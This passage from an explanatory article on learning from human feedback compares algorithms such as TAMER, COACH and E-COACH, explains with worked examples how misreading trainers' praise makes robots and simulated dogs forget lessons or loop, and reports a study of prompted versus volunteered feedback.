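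Specialists disagree about how to classify the algorithms. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) says that Advise treats feedback as labels for actions and TAMER treats it as reward. A paper by an overlapping group, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), classifies the same algorithms differently, with Advise under reward and TAMER under value, meaning a judgment that takes future behavior into account. If an algorithm fits two descriptions, its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

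The 2021 survey also describes evidence from Loftin and colleagues that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. Experience training pets can affect which approach people take. A program that interprets all feedback the same way will therefore misunderstand some trainers, and the survey suggests building programs that infer each trainer's approach during training.

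### When weaker praise undoes a lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues showed how a misreading of feedback can affect a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that could send +1, +4 or −1, while the robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned each of five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer tried to build up from parts.

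TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons, and the researchers built an example to show why. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with a rapid burst of rewards, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

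The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying. Suppose the estimate was 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward, and the learning rate was 0.5. A reward of 1 lowers the estimate for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is below the estimate for driving forward. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

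In this demonstration, one expert trainer who knew how both algorithms worked deliberately let rewards fade. It shows that TAMER is a poor match for fading praise. Whether ordinary trainers would cause the same failure also depends on how they teach, and the dog experiments supply part of the answer. In Experiment 2b, the average reward for a correct intermediate step fell from about 0.89 to 0.43. Suppose a teacher had once given a short-sighted dog with a learning rate of 0.9 praise worth 0.5 for stepping back along the path, as state trainers do. The dog would start turning back once her reward for going forward had faded to 0.43.

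In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, people did best with short-sighted, forgetful dogs, but they trained each dog for only 40 steps. Over a longer lesson, such a dog might forget some of what it had learned just because its teacher was satisfied.

### Feedback of the wrong kind

In 2021, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* used proofs and simulated trainers to examine mismatches more systematically. It considered three kinds of feedback: an action's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the target policy, and the action's advantage.

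TAMER does badly with immediate rewards because it chooses the action with the highest reward now. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* identifies the opposite fault in COACH, which acts as if the discount factor γ were 1. In an example like the paper's, going right gives a reward of 10 at once, while going left gives 4 and then another 10. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless. The paper's abstract says COACH can fall short with all three kinds of feedback, although a later section says it should do well with advantages.

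A modified version, E-COACH, gives later steps less weight. The paper proves that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though not necessarily to the best policy. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER failed with immediate rewards and struggled with advantages.

The paper also argues that a reward maximizer will learn the target policy from the 1s and 0s, which seems to contradict Ho and colleagues' result. The argument depends on the learner receiving a 1 at every step forever if it follows the target policy, much as in Knox and Stone's continuing tasks. Fido's lesson, however, ends when he gets home, after four steps. If leaving the garden counts as correct and γ = 0.9, his discounted total would be 3.44 for going home and 7.88 for circling. So whether "right" and "wrong" can safely serve as rewards depends on what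 happens after the learner reaches the goal.

This analysis used no feedback from people. It shows which misreadings of feedback are harmful, but a designer still has to find out which kind of feedback people give. The paper relies on Ho and colleagues for that, citing their evidence that trainers don't typically give immediate rewards.

### Feedback that people volunteer

Researchers have recently begun to study when people give robots feedback, as well as how much. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot made deliveries around them. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot had kept enough distance. The system prompted 21 of them after every third crate, and the other 23 could open the feedback window whenever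 they wanted.

| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Volunteered feedback was a better guide than prompted feedback to how safe people later said they had felt. This suggests that whether someone responds is itself informative. SABL could use that information because it interprets silence, while a plain sum of rewards would leave it out. Prompted participants may also have approved for other reasons. They were prompted just after the robot had finished a job, and because it always stopped before a collision, its distance was in a sense always sufficient. The robot also learned nothing during the session, so nobody could see their feedback take effect.

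The result matters for the dog experiments because Ho and colleagues asked for a response after every step. Being asked may have led people to praise some intermediate steps they would otherwise have let pass, and so caused some of the loops. It can't be the whole explanation, because Knox and Stone's trainers pressed a key only when they chose to, and most of them still produced loops.

Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people gave learning robots feedback through ratings, comparisons, corrections, speech or brain signals. They note that all of this feedback must be converted into a reward score that the learning algorithm can use. When the studies measured people's feedback, they most often counted how much people gave. That count helps a designer decide whether there is enough data to train on, but it can't show whether a person giving a thumbs-up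 meant "that was right" or "here is your reward".
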